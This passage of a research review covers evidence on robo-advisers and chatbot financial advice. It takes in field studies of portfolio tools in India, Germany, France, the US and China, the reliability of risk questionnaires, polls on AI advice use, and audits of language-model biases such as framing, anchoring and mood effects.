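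Low take-up makes this calculation imprecise. Suppose the advertising persuades 2% of clients to join, and joining raises the share of their portfolio in risky assets by 10 percentage points. The average for all contacted clients then rises by only 0.2 points. If clients' risky shares typically vary by 35 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 0.4 points, twice the size of the effect. The paper does not report results from this test, and most studies of robo-advisers rely on weaker methods.

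### A portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage

The tool that D'Acunto and colleagues studied starts with the shares a client already owns and can add up to 15 heavily traded ones. It uses three years of prices to calculate the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. It then lists the trades needed to reach that mix, all of which the client can place with one click.

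Clients who had owned only one or two shares roughly doubled the number they held. Their portfolios became less volatile and performed better relative to the market. Clients who had owned more than ten shares ended up with slightly fewer. They traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not change.

The researchers also measured three biases before and after each client first used the tool. The disposition effect is again the share of gains sold minus the share of losses sold. Trend chasing is the number of days the share price rose in the five days before a purchase. The rank effect is the tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio and ignore the rest. The table gives the figures for the best performers.

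| Bias | Before using the tool | Change after using it | Change in a stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect (percentage points) | 2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Trend chasing (days out of five) | 2.45 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Rank effect, best performers (percentage points) | 22 | −5.7 | −5.8 |

The disposition effect fell by about 30% and the rank effect by about 26%. The result for trend chasing means little because these clients were not chasing trends to begin with. If shares rise on about half of all days, a person who ignores recent prices will buy after an average of 2.5 rising days out of five.

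The improvement may come from the tool's own trades. The tool sells winners and losers without regard to purchase price, so clients who accept its trades will look less biased even if the trades they choose themselves have not changed. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this effect from learning.

The stricter comparison uses a campaign in which the brokerage asked its human advisers to call clients and promote the tool. The researchers measured the change among clients who answered and used the tool during the call, then subtracted the change among clients called the same day who did not answer. Suppose the disposition effect fell from 2.0 to 1.1 points in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.9 in the second. The estimated effect of the tool would be −0.9 − (−0.1) = −0.8 points. A market rally that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

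The comparison is between clients who answered the call and agreed to use the tool, and clients who missed the call and did not use the tool within the next 30 days. Missing a call is largely a matter of chance, but everyone in the first group was willing to use the tool, while the second group includes many clients who were not. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who did not would have been fairer.

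Two other results from this comparison are reasons for caution. The fall in portfolio risk disappeared, although lower risk is the main benefit diversification should bring. Clients who used the tool also beat the comparison group by 3.1 percentage points in a month, which is too much for better diversification to explain. Much of that gap is probably due to chance or to the remaining differences between the groups.

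Clients with the strongest disposition effect also seemed to benefit most. About 85% of the most biased quarter of clients improved, compared with about 60% of the least biased quarter. But some of the most biased clients will have had an unusual few months before they used the tool, and their scores would have fallen anyway.

### Robo-advisers in the United States and Germany

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied people who had managed their own money before joining a large US robo-adviser. After joining, they held more index funds, put less of their money in their home market and paid lower fees, and their Sharpe ratios rose. An earlier draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), attributed the improvement mainly to lower risk.

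Vanguard ran the service and employed Utkus when the draft appeared. The service required at least $50,000, and its typical client had about $282,000. The largest gains went to people who had held few risky assets or index funds, or who had little investing experience. The results are therefore much more informative about comfortable savers with badly arranged portfolios than about people with little to invest.

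Loos and colleagues give the clearest estimates of how much portfolios changed. They studied 11,145 clients who joined the German robo-adviser between 2014 and 2017, of whom 4,488 already had accounts at the bank. Joining raised the share of their portfolios in risky assets by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6%, and the share in index funds by 20.6 points, from about 12%. It also cut the excess weight on German investments by 10.1 points.

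Some of this follows from the service's design, because clients could join only by investing through it and it listed the cheapest funds first. The rise in risky assets was 9.7 points for clients who had previously made their own decisions and 5.2 points for those who had used a human adviser.

Loos and colleagues tested whether their results arose because people joined when they already wanted to change their investments. They compared clients who joined after the bank contacted them with clients who joined unprompted. If existing plans explained the results, the unprompted clients should have changed their investments more, but they changed less. This makes it less likely that existing plans explain all the results, though the clients the bank contacted still chose to join.

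Michael Reher and Stanislav Sokolinski studied what happened when a major US robo-adviser cut its minimum account from $5,000 to $500. More middle-class households joined, and those that did took more investment risk and had higher expected returns. The lower minimum did not bring in more of the poorest households. The company chose the date of the cut, so a sudden rise in sign-ups at that moment is unlikely to be the result of many people independently changing their minds.

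### Alerts in French workplace savings plans

When a robo-adviser trades automatically, its account records cannot show whether clients would keep acting on advice. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser that leaves each later decision to the client. The asset manager Amundi, where Brière works, introduced it in French workplace savings plans in 2017. The software asks about risk, financial knowledge and time horizon, then recommends a mix of the funds the employer already offers. If the client accepts, the software moves the money. If the portfolio later drifts too far from the target, the software emails the client, who can log in and approve a correction.

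The researchers compared clients who joined with people who started signing up and then declined. Because the researchers knew the rule for sending alerts, they could work out when those who declined would have received one.

Clients who joined logged in 0.28 more times a month, up from an average of about one. In months with an alert, they were 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance than people who had declined the service but would have received an alert, about 10% of whom rebalanced anyway. Those who declined tended to move further from their earlier mix when they rebalanced, while clients who joined bought shares after prices fell and sold after prices rose.

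Clients who adopted automated advice increased their holdings of shares by 3 percentage points, from an average of 22%, and earned 2.6 points more a year after fees. Bianchi and Brière argue that this was not luck, because they get almost the same figure when they estimate the gain from the funds' exposure to market movements. But that estimate uses the market's actual returns from those years, and when they assume constant expected returns instead, the gain falls to between 0.5 and 1 point a year.

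The long-run benefit depends heavily on the assumed increase in annual return. Bianchi and Brière estimate that an extra 2.6 percentage points a year would add about 19,000 euros to an average account of 34,811 euros over 17 years. The same calculation with 0.5 to 1 point gives roughly 3,100 to 6,400 euros.

They also compared clients who joined with people who declined but already held nearly the recommended mix, and estimate that a little under half of the gain came from rebalancing. Rebalancing involves selling after rises and buying after falls, which works best when prices recover quickly, as they did in 2019 and 2020. A long decline would have been a harder test.

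*Robo-Advising for Small Investors* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021), an earlier version of the study, contains stronger evidence that the recommendation itself changes how much risk people take. Each client received a score from 1 to 10, and the recommended share of equities jumped at scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Clients just above and just below a threshold were almost identical, but those just above it ended up with 5 percentage points more in equities. The same draft estimated the overall effect of joining at 8.6 points, almost three times the later estimate, so the size of that effect remains uncertain.

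### Do people learn from the adviser?

In *Beyond Performance*, Hao, Hu and colleagues tested whether clients of a robo-adviser also made better decisions with the money they still managed themselves, which would make the service more valuable. They studied BangNiTou, a Chinese robo-adviser that Vanguard runs jointly with Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. One of the researchers works for Ant Group.

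The study covers 74,090 people who joined BangNiTou in the second half of 2020. Their average age was 31, and the median adopter had about 24,000 yuan (3,800 dollars) on Alipay. BangNiTou managed its portfolios without asking for approval of each trade, but the median adopter gave it only about 1,000 yuan, so the researchers could see how people managed the rest.

BangNiTou's portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than its users' own accounts because they were less volatile, but they returned less over the same months. A young saver with decades to invest might reasonably have preferred the higher return.

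After adopting automated advice, people spread the money in their own accounts more widely. The concentration of their portfolios fell by 0.2 standard deviations compared with similar people who had not adopted it. Their tendency to trade funds one at a time without considering the whole portfolio also fell, by 0.15 standard deviations.

The effects on which funds adopters bought were much smaller. Relative to the comparison group, their purchases of funds that had recently attracted attention fell by 0.06 standard deviations, their purchases of recent winners by about 0.03, and their preference for funds with lottery-like returns by about 0.02. Adopters still moved further towards lottery-like funds and recent winners after joining, but by less than the comparison group did.

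To isolate the effect of joining BangNiTou, Hao and colleagues used an advertising campaign in which Alipay showed pop-up advertisements to randomly chosen users. About 8.1% of the people who saw an advertisement joined, compared with 3.5% of those who did not see one. The random selection let the researchers estimate the effect of joining on people persuaded by the advertisement. Five of the six improvements in their own accounts remained significant.

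This evidence is weaker than evidence from a true randomized trial. The researchers kept only people who traded in the months before and after joining, which cut the difference in sign-up rates from 4.6 percentage points to 2.5. They then matched each adopter with a similar non-adopter. Both steps depend on what people did after seeing the advertisement, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. They report similar results without the matching. The advertisement could also have reminded people to diversify even if they never joined.

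People may have learned mostly by copying their BangNiTou portfolios. Those who read BangNiTou's quarterly reports put 1.11% of their own fund purchases into funds from their BangNiTou portfolio, compared with 0.92% for those who did not. Readers of the app's articles on investing were no more likely to copy the portfolio.

The European studies found less learning. German clients became slightly more diversified in the accounts they managed themselves, but the changes were much smaller than in their whole portfolios, and their preference for German investments increased. In France, clients who signed up for automated advice on one savings contract did not raise the share of equities in their other contracts. Automated advice that improves the portfolios it manages is therefore unlikely to change much how clients invest the rest of their money.

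### Declining advice and overriding it

Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012) worked with a large German brokerage that offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. Only about 5% accepted. Those who most needed the advice were the least likely to accept it, and those who did accept hardly followed it, so their portfolios improved very little.

D'Acunto and colleagues argue that their Indian tool helped poorly diversified clients more than the German advice did because it was easier to act on. Indian clients could carry out the advice with one click, while German customers had to do it themselves. The two studies also differ in country, decade and type of customer, so comparing them cannot prove this explanation.

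Many people don't join an advice service even when it makes the advice easy to carry out. By November 2018, about 647,000 French employees had access to Amundi's service. About 190,000 started signing up, and 14,635 joined, or 2.3% of those with access. Some of the others probably had little to gain. Among people who saw a recommendation, those whose portfolios were furthest from it were the most likely to accept.

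Clients may act on automated advice less often when markets fall. During the falls of late 2018 and early 2020, French clients rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Loss aversion is one possible reason, because rebalancing after a fall means buying more of what has just lost money, but some people may have wanted to keep cash at the start of the pandemic. Clients who did rebalance followed the recommendation about 85% of the time, and this rate hardly changed in falling markets.

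Ignoring alerts cost the French clients little on average, since automatic rebalancing would have earned them only about 0.05 percentage points more a year. But one client in twenty lost at least 2.9 points a year by keeping control, and one in twenty gained at least 1.3 points.

Ruyi Ge and colleagues (2021) studied a robo-adviser on a peer-to-peer lending platform, where individuals lend directly to borrowers. Lenders who had suffered more defaults on loans they picked themselves were less likely to adopt it. Adopters changed how much they used it in response to its recent results, which often reduced their returns.

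Less is known about clients who leave. In Bianchi and Brière's earlier draft, no client who joined had cancelled by November 2018, but the service had begun only 15 months earlier. The Indian, German and Chinese records are also short, and none covers a crisis like that of 2008.

*Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues, 2019) also covers that crisis, but it compares real brokerage accounts from 2003 to 2012 with simulated robo-advisers for the same investors. The simulation avoids selection bias from who chooses to join. However, it assumes that clients never panic and leave, so it shows what a robo-adviser could have earned for people who stuck with it.

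### Apps that hold people's attention

Bianchi and Brière treat more frequent logins as a benefit, but more attention does not always help investors. Indian clients also logged in on about one extra day a month after using the portfolio tool, and those who were already diversified responded by trading more and paying more in fees for the same returns.

*Attention Utility* (Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2024) found in brokerage login records that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news about their shares that they already know. This selective attention affects their trading, because logging in to enjoy a gain also gives them a chance to trade.

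Brad Barber and colleagues (2022) used daily counts of how many users held each stock to study trading on Robinhood, a US app with a simple design and no commission. On a typical day, 35% of Robinhood users' net purchases were in ten stocks, compared with 24% for retail investors generally. The stocks Robinhood users bought most heavily trailed comparable investments by 4.7% on average over the next 20 trading days.

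Inexperienced investors may choose Robinhood, so the difference could come from the users and not the app. Barber and colleagues found evidence that both matter. The app's list of "top movers" showed the shares with the largest price changes in either direction, and Robinhood users were especially likely to buy both large gainers and large losers. When the app went down, retail trading fell most in the shares attracting the most attention. The counts do not include when each person bought and sold, so they cannot be used to calculate what any individual user earned.

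An alert about a drifting portfolio and a list of top movers both bring people back to an app, so counts of logins or trades would make both features look successful. The French alert compared a client's holdings with a plan the client had already accepted, and correcting the drift carried no trading fee. The Robinhood list directed everyone to the same few shares, whatever they already owned.

### Early field evidence on chatbots

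Chatbot advisers are harder to study in this way because different companies usually hold the conversations and the trading records. Researchers need both to tell whether a user acted after a chat and which trades followed it. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT that reads linked accounts brings the two together, so a study like the French one is now technically possible.

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2025) studied the question indirectly by examining trading in US shares during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell, and it fell more for companies with fresh news, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news before trading. Investors did not choose when the outages happened, so the drop is good evidence that ChatGPT affected trading. It cannot show who the investors were, whether they asked for recommendations or whether they made better decisions.

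A chatbot that recommends a fund and leaves the user to buy it most resembles the German brokerage's free advice, which few people accepted and fewer followed. But chatbot users start the conversation themselves, often with a decision already in mind. They may therefore follow the advice more often than the brokerage's customers did, but a larger share of the advice may also go to people who were about to trade anyway.

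## Questionnaires and surveys: what users tell an adviser about themselves

Account records show what clients did with advice, but the advice depended on what clients had told the adviser, often a few answers about their attitude to risk. Most of what researchers know about who uses AI for money questions, and whether it helps them, also comes from people's own answers.

### From answers to a portfolio

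Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, cite a review of more than 200 robo-advisers. Most of them chose portfolios by mean-variance analysis, which weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance (the square of its volatility). If a client puts a share w of their money in stocks and the rest in a safe asset, the software chooses the w that maximises

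wμ − (γ/2)w²σ²

where μ is the expected return of stocks above the safe rate, σ is their volatility and γ is the client's risk aversion. The answer is w = μ/(γσ²). With μ at 10% and σ at 20%, the values in one of Capponi and colleagues' illustrations, this comes to 2.5/γ.

The adviser uses the questionnaire to set γ, which determines the client's risk category. Wealthfront, for example, used risk scores from 0.5 to 10 in steps of half a point. Suppose a simpler robo-adviser asks four questions, scores each answer from 0 to 4 and adds up the points.

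| Total score | Risk aversion (γ) | Money in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 10 | 25% |
| 5–8 | 5 | 50% |
| 9–12 | 3.33 | 75% |
| 13–16 | 2.5 | 100% |

A client scores 7 on the first three questions. In the last question, the client starts with 10,000 euros and chooses between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. The client takes the sure gain, which scores 0, and the software puts half the client's money in shares.

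Now the firm rewrites the last question. The client starts with 11,000 euros and chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. In both versions, the client ends up with either 10,500 euros for certain or an even chance of 10,000 or 11,000. But prospect theory predicts that people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, so the client now takes the gamble, scores 4 points and moves up a band, to 75% in shares. If share prices then fall by 30%, the client loses 2,250 euros of every 10,000 instead of 1,500.

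Real questionnaires usually have more questions, so each one has less effect. The scoring also varies between firms. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) cite a 2018 study by Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz, which found that robo-advisers turned short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways.

### How well answers predict behaviour

People who say they are willing to take risks hold more shares, but how many more depends on the question. Bakshi and colleagues analysed a US Federal Reserve survey in which households chose one of four statements about risk, from taking substantial risks to taking none. Among households with similar age, education, income and wealth, those one step more willing to take risks held 10.4 percentage points more of their financial assets in shares. A later wave used a scale from 0 to 10, and each step was associated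 with a difference of only 0.9 points, or about 9 points across the whole scale. Holdings are an imperfect test of these answers, because many households leave their portfolios alone for years.

Different measures of risk attitude also correlate only weakly. Renato Frey, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave about 1,500 people 39 measures of three kinds: stated willingness to take risks, reports of risky habits, and tasks such as choosing between gambles. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlations were 0.08 to 0.20 within each kind and 0.03 to 0.13 across kinds. A correlation of 0.1 means that one measure accounts for 1% of the variation in another.

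Even so, Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a tendency shared across the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor captured 61% of the variation their model explained. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. Many questions together can therefore measure something stable that a single question mostly misses.

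Weak agreement between methods of measuring risk attitude may mean that people work out their attitude only when someone asks, or that the methods measure different things. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* points out that two choices contradict each other only under a theory in which both should reveal the same preference. A client who refuses a hypothetical coin flip but holds a share fund may be consistent.

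If an adviser can use only one method, plain questions are more dependable than game-like tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 579,114 people and found that stated attitudes and reported habits were much more stable over time than behaviour in tasks.

A single plain question is still unreliable. In the Federal Reserve survey, the same person answered the four-statement question in 2007 and 2009 in 3,712 households, and 41% chose a different statement the second time. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47. Averaging several equally good questions should help. If one question has a reliability of ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k such questions as

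kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

so three questions would reach 1.41/1.94, or 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues did not test this with a validated set of questions.

### Answers after a market fall

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2018) surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 financial crisis and found that the clients had become substantially more risk averse. To test whether fear could be the reason, they showed some students a scene from a horror film. Those students valued a gamble 27% less than students who had not seen the scene.

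The US survey also spans the crisis, but the average answer barely moved, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale. Most individual changes cancelled out, so a shared reaction to the crash explains little of the 41%. Some changes were probably random, and others may have followed events such as a lost job or an inheritance. In a separate study with no crisis, 36% of 171 people moved by at least two points on a 0-to-10 scale within six months.

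### How often to ask

An adviser that never repeats its questions will miss changes such as a client losing a job, while one that asks every month will pick up clients' reactions to every market scare. Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off.

In the model, a client's true risk aversion occasionally changes for personal reasons that the robo-adviser can't observe. When asked, the client reports a distorted figure:

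reported γ = true γ × e^(−β × average monthly surprise)

The surprise is the market's return minus its expected return, averaged over the months since the adviser last asked. The number β measures how strongly the client overreacts.

Suppose β is 4 and the client's true γ is 5, which puts 50% in shares under the simple formula above. Over three months, the market returns 15 percentage points less than expected, an average surprise of −5 points a month. The client reports a γ of 5 × e^0.2, or 6.1, and the adviser cuts the share to 41%. If the adviser had asked only once that year, and the other nine months had gone as expected, the average surprise would have been −1.25 points a month. The client would have reported 5.26 and kept 48% in shares.

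Capponi and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the average gap between the risk tolerance the adviser uses and the client's true risk tolerance. In their illustrations, a client has a 5% chance each month of a personal change in attitude. With β at 4, the formula gives an average gap of about 18% when the adviser asks monthly, 12% when it asks every four months and 18% when it asks yearly. If the chance of a change is only 1% a month, the best interval is about eleven months.

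The best interval between questionnaires is longer when markets are more volatile or clients overreact more, and shorter when clients' personal circumstances change more often or by larger amounts. The adviser should be in constant contact with a client who never overreacts, and only needs to question a client once if the client's circumstances never change.

Wealthfront allowed clients to change their risk score once a month and encouraged those who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another manager. Dutch law requires pension funds and insurers to ask members about risk at least every five years, according to *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats*.

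The model treats the client's reaction to the market as a bias, although fear that lasts may be a real preference. It also assumes that each new answer replaces the last one. Bakshi and colleagues suggest keeping a returning client's earlier answers and using the average, which would let an adviser ask more often without following every swing. Capponi and colleagues expect more distortion when market events trigger the contact than when it follows a fixed schedule. Chatbot users choose when to start a conversation, and many will probably do so just after the market falls.

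### Finding out what a client wants by conversation

Unlike a form, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions and explain terms the client doesn't know. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues tested how well this works with 64 recruits. Each participant read a short description of an invented investor with three preferences, such as regular dividends, and played that investor in a chat. The chatbot asked questions until it judged that it had covered the relevant preferences.

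The chatbot identified 70% of the preferences correctly, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. It came close to the expert for a growth investor and a cautious investor, but scored only 53% for a risk-taking investor who looked for undervalued companies. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares. Others gave contradictory answers, such as wanting shares in non-essential consumer goods while avoiding companies whose profits follow the economy, even though sales of such goods also follow it. The chatbot sometimes recorded preferences the participant had never expressed instead of pointing out the conflict.

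These errors carried over into decisions. Participants discussed four shares with the chatbot and then ranked them. The average correlation between their rankings and an expert's was 0.11 when the chatbot knew nothing about the investor, 0.48 when it had identified most of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 when it had got most of them wrong. In the last case, participants tended to prefer the less suitable shares. Participants trusted the chatbot about equally whether or not it used their preferences.

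The study is small. The human expert interviewed only three people per investor, so the expert's 89% for the risk-taking investor is eight preferences out of nine. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even a better model would need to ask clients what they mean by a contradictory answer.

Current models also rely heavily on what the client says about risk, as Ross and Lo found with OpenAI's models. They object that, although reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio, hardly any would let one answer outweigh a client's age, income and time horizon. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.4, weighted client characteristics more evenly. Requiring the models to search the web made portfolios more diversified but, for three of the four models, also more similar across clients.

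Bakshi and colleagues gave seven current models the profiles of 800 real households, once with the household's 2007 answer about risk and once with its 2009 answer, and kept everything else the same. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Some movement is right, because a changed answer carries some information. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much. The reliability of the answer is 0.47, and facts such as age and income predict 21% of the variation in it. The best estimate of the client's true attitude should therefore move by

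(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

of a level for each level the answer changes. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. The calculation treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as noise, and it assumes that a model told the answer is very reliable shows its full response to risk attitude. If the true reliability were 0.8, one model would be about right and the others would move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far.

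Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most of them more stable. But for clients who had refused all financial risk, it also raised the average recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22%. For a client whose caution is real, that recommendation overrides a clear instruction.

Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test, a one-level change moved the advice by 33.5 points when the adviser didn't ask about it. When the adviser asked and the client said the change was a slip, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly more than it had without the question. Real clients will give vaguer replies than the scripted ones, so the benefit in practice is likely to be smaller.

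### Who says they use AI advice

Estimates of how many people use AI for money questions vary widely, largely because pollsters count different people. The table compares the Gallup and FCA figures with those from three other polls. The bank TD ran one, reported in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, and the personal finance company Intuit Credit Karma ran another, reported in The Decision Magazine. The third is Canadian, from JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance* (2026).

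| Poll | People counted | Share using AI for money questions |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | UK adults | 16% |
| Gallup | US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year | 18% |
| JD Power | Canadians who use AI | 41% |
| Intuit Credit Karma | Adults who had used generative AI | About 67% |
| TD | Gen Z adults | 77% |

News reports often leave out which group a survey percentage describes. ADA News' *Why AI advice may be unreliable in personal finance* gives what appears to be the Credit Karma figure as nearly two-thirds of all adults. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) reports Gallup's 18% of guidance-seekers as 18% of all US adults.

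The age pattern is more dependable than any of the totals, because Gallup and TD both find that use falls steadily from younger to older generations. Cost may be part of the reason. Morga (*Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, 2026) reports from the Gallup data that only 14% of Gen Z adults who sought guidance went to a professional adviser.

All of these figures leave out people who received automated advice without noticing. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC surveyed a nationally representative panel of 4,073 US adults. Only 7% said they had encountered AI in investment advice from a financial company, and 16% were unsure whether they had encountered it in any dealings with such a company.

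### Stated trust and actual use

People's trust in a source of financial advice is a poor predictor of whether they use it. About eight in ten US adults told Gallup they had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only a third of those who sought guidance went to one. About three in ten had at least some confidence in AI. People use sources that are free and easy to reach, and they may ask a chatbot what an index fund is even if they don't trust it to choose one for them.

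Polls also use "trust" in very different questions. In TD's poll, 62% trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, while 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously. The headline figure in Financial Planning's *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance* comes from another poll.

Polls also differ on whether people act on the advice. *AI financial advice sparks demand for human advisors among Gen Z* (Randall, 2026) cites research by the insurer New York Life, which found that most Americans who consult AI about money do not act on what it tells them. JD Power found that 73% of the Canadians who used it for financial advice did act. Acting could mean cancelling a subscription or moving a pension, so the two results may not conflict.

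### Self-reported losses and sponsored polls

The most repeated figure on the harm from AI financial advice comes from a 2025 poll by Pearl.com, an AI platform for professional services. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that 20% of people had acted on financial advice from AI and 19% had lost $100 or more from following it. If both percentages refer to all adults, 95% of those who acted on the advice lost that much, which is hard to believe. If the 19% refers only to people who acted on the advice, about 4% of adults did.

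*Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, a summary of Kessel (2025) on the website of a body that promotes human financial planners, presents the figure as a share of people who took AI advice in its headline and as a share of Americans in its text. In July 2026, PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain* (2026) still gave the figure as 19% of 2,000 adults.

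Pearl let respondents decide what counted as bad advice and did not ask how they had lost the money. The total could include both a tax penalty caused by a chatbot's error and a loss on a sound index fund that happened to fall that month.

Reports of benefits are no more reliable. In Credit Karma's poll, about 80% of people who took AI financial advice said it had improved their finances. In a Harris Poll for NerdWallet, a financial comparison site, 39% of 496 users said a chatbot had helped their finances and 29% said it had hurt them. None of these users could know what would have happened without the advice, and a rising market makes almost any investment advice look good.

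Survey sponsors can have an interest in either human or automated advice. Edward Jones, which paid for the Gallup poll, sells human advice, and its head of wealth management called the public's low trust in AI good news for advisers. That doesn't make Gallup's count of users wrong, because sponsors influence the questions asked and the results publicised more than the answers. A poll that makes clear whom its percentages cover and asks about a specific action is reasonable evidence of who uses AI advice, whoever paid for it. For gains and losses, account records are much better evidence than people's memories.

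## Audits of chatbot advisers for biases of their own

Someone who has followed a chatbot's advice cannot know what it would have recommended if they had worded the question differently. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question hundreds of times in separate sessions and changing one detail. The audits described here used models with no instruction to promote a product, so any slant in the answers came from the model or the question.

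### How an audit works

An auditor picks a feature that should not affect the advice, such as the order of two funds, and writes two versions of a question that differ only in that feature. The auditor has to submit each version to the model many times, because models often give different answers to the same question.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 times whether to buy a bond that has a 90% chance of keeping its credit rating, and the chatbot says yes 70 times. The auditor then describes the same bond as having a 10% chance of losing its rating, and the chatbot says yes 45 times out of 100. The standard error of the 25-point gap is

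√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.068, or 6.8 points,

so chance alone would almost never produce it. With only ten runs of each version, the standard error would be 21 points and the gap could easily be luck. For this reason *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a benchmark for high-stakes advice, compares the effect of rewording with the variation between repeated runs.

A pair of questions can show that a model is inconsistent, but not which answer is better. To judge the quality of the advice, auditors compare it with an index fund, an economic model or the recommendations of human professionals.

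### Framing, anchoring and loss aversion

Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans (2026) ran the broadest audit using paired questions, which is also the source of the bond example. According to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?*, it covered 48 models and 11 biases, with 25 pairs of questions for each bias. Schmitt's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026) reports that the models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the question described it positively.

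To test for anchoring, the researchers gave the models everything they needed to value a share and added that it had traded at 50 dollars a year earlier. The old price influenced the valuations. This test is less clean than the bond test, because an old price can be evidence of what other investors knew at the time, whereas keeping a rating 90% of the time and losing it 10% of the time are two descriptions of the same fact.

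Newer models were less susceptible to framing and anchoring but much more averse to losses, which could make them a poor match for clients who can tolerate losses.

### Better forecasts and more human preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They put classic psychology questions to 12 models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six questions concerned preferences, such as whether to take a sure gain or a gamble, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how to judge a probability. They counted an answer to a preference question as "human-like" if most people give it but expected utility theory rules it out. The table shows one family's results for each type of question.

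| | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: human-like answers to 6 preference questions | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini: correct answers to 10 belief questions | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Two further tasks showed the same pattern. In one, models forecast a series of numbers that tended to drift back toward its average. If half of any deviation lasts until the next period, for example, a value 10 above average should be followed by one about 5 above. Small models, like people, forecast as if more of the deviation would last, while large models' forecasts were nearly correct. In the other task, models used charts of share prices to decide how much to invest. How eye-catching the chart was affected large models' decisions more than small models', and it affects people's decisions too.

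Because there are only six preference questions, one changed answer makes a big difference to a model's score. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer versions have replaced them all. But Keshavarz and his co-authors found that loss aversion grew in newer models, which suggests that the trend in preferences continued.

### An irrelevant picture

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested whether a mood can leak into a recommendation. The experiment resembles the one that Kuhnen and Knutson ran in a brain scanner. In each of six rounds, a model chose between a bond that always paid 3 dollars and a share that either gained or lost 10. A good share gained three-quarters of the time and a bad one a quarter of the time, and the model had to learn from the results which kind it faced. If p is the probability that the share is good, it pays on average

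5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 dollars,

which beats the bond when p is above 0.8. Starting from even odds, each gain triples the odds that the share is good, so p is 75% after one gain and 90% after two. A model that cares only about the average payout should therefore buy the share after two gains but not after one.

Before each choice, each model saw an image, such as a successful marriage proposal or a sports team in defeat, and described what it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the image had nothing to do with the investment. The models still chose the share 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. But when Zheng asked them for the probability that the share was good, their answers were nearly correct after both kinds of image.

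Zheng concludes that a model can hold the right belief and still make the wrong choice. The order of the questions weakens that conclusion. In the main version, the model estimated the probability after it had chosen and seen the result, several steps after the image. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the image shifted the estimate too. The estimates in the main version may therefore have been correct only because the image's influence had faded.

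The influence seems to have come through the model's words, because the image itself made no significant difference once Zheng accounted for how positive the model's description was. Real chats often contain emotional material too, so a user who has been celebrating a new baby with a chatbot could get riskier advice than one who has been complaining about a landlord, even if their finances were identical.

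Zheng used eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and found similar results with older models from Anthropic and Google. The images had less effect on the GPT-5 models than on earlier ones, so the 16.8-point average probably overstates the effect on current chatbots.

### What chatbots put in a portfolio

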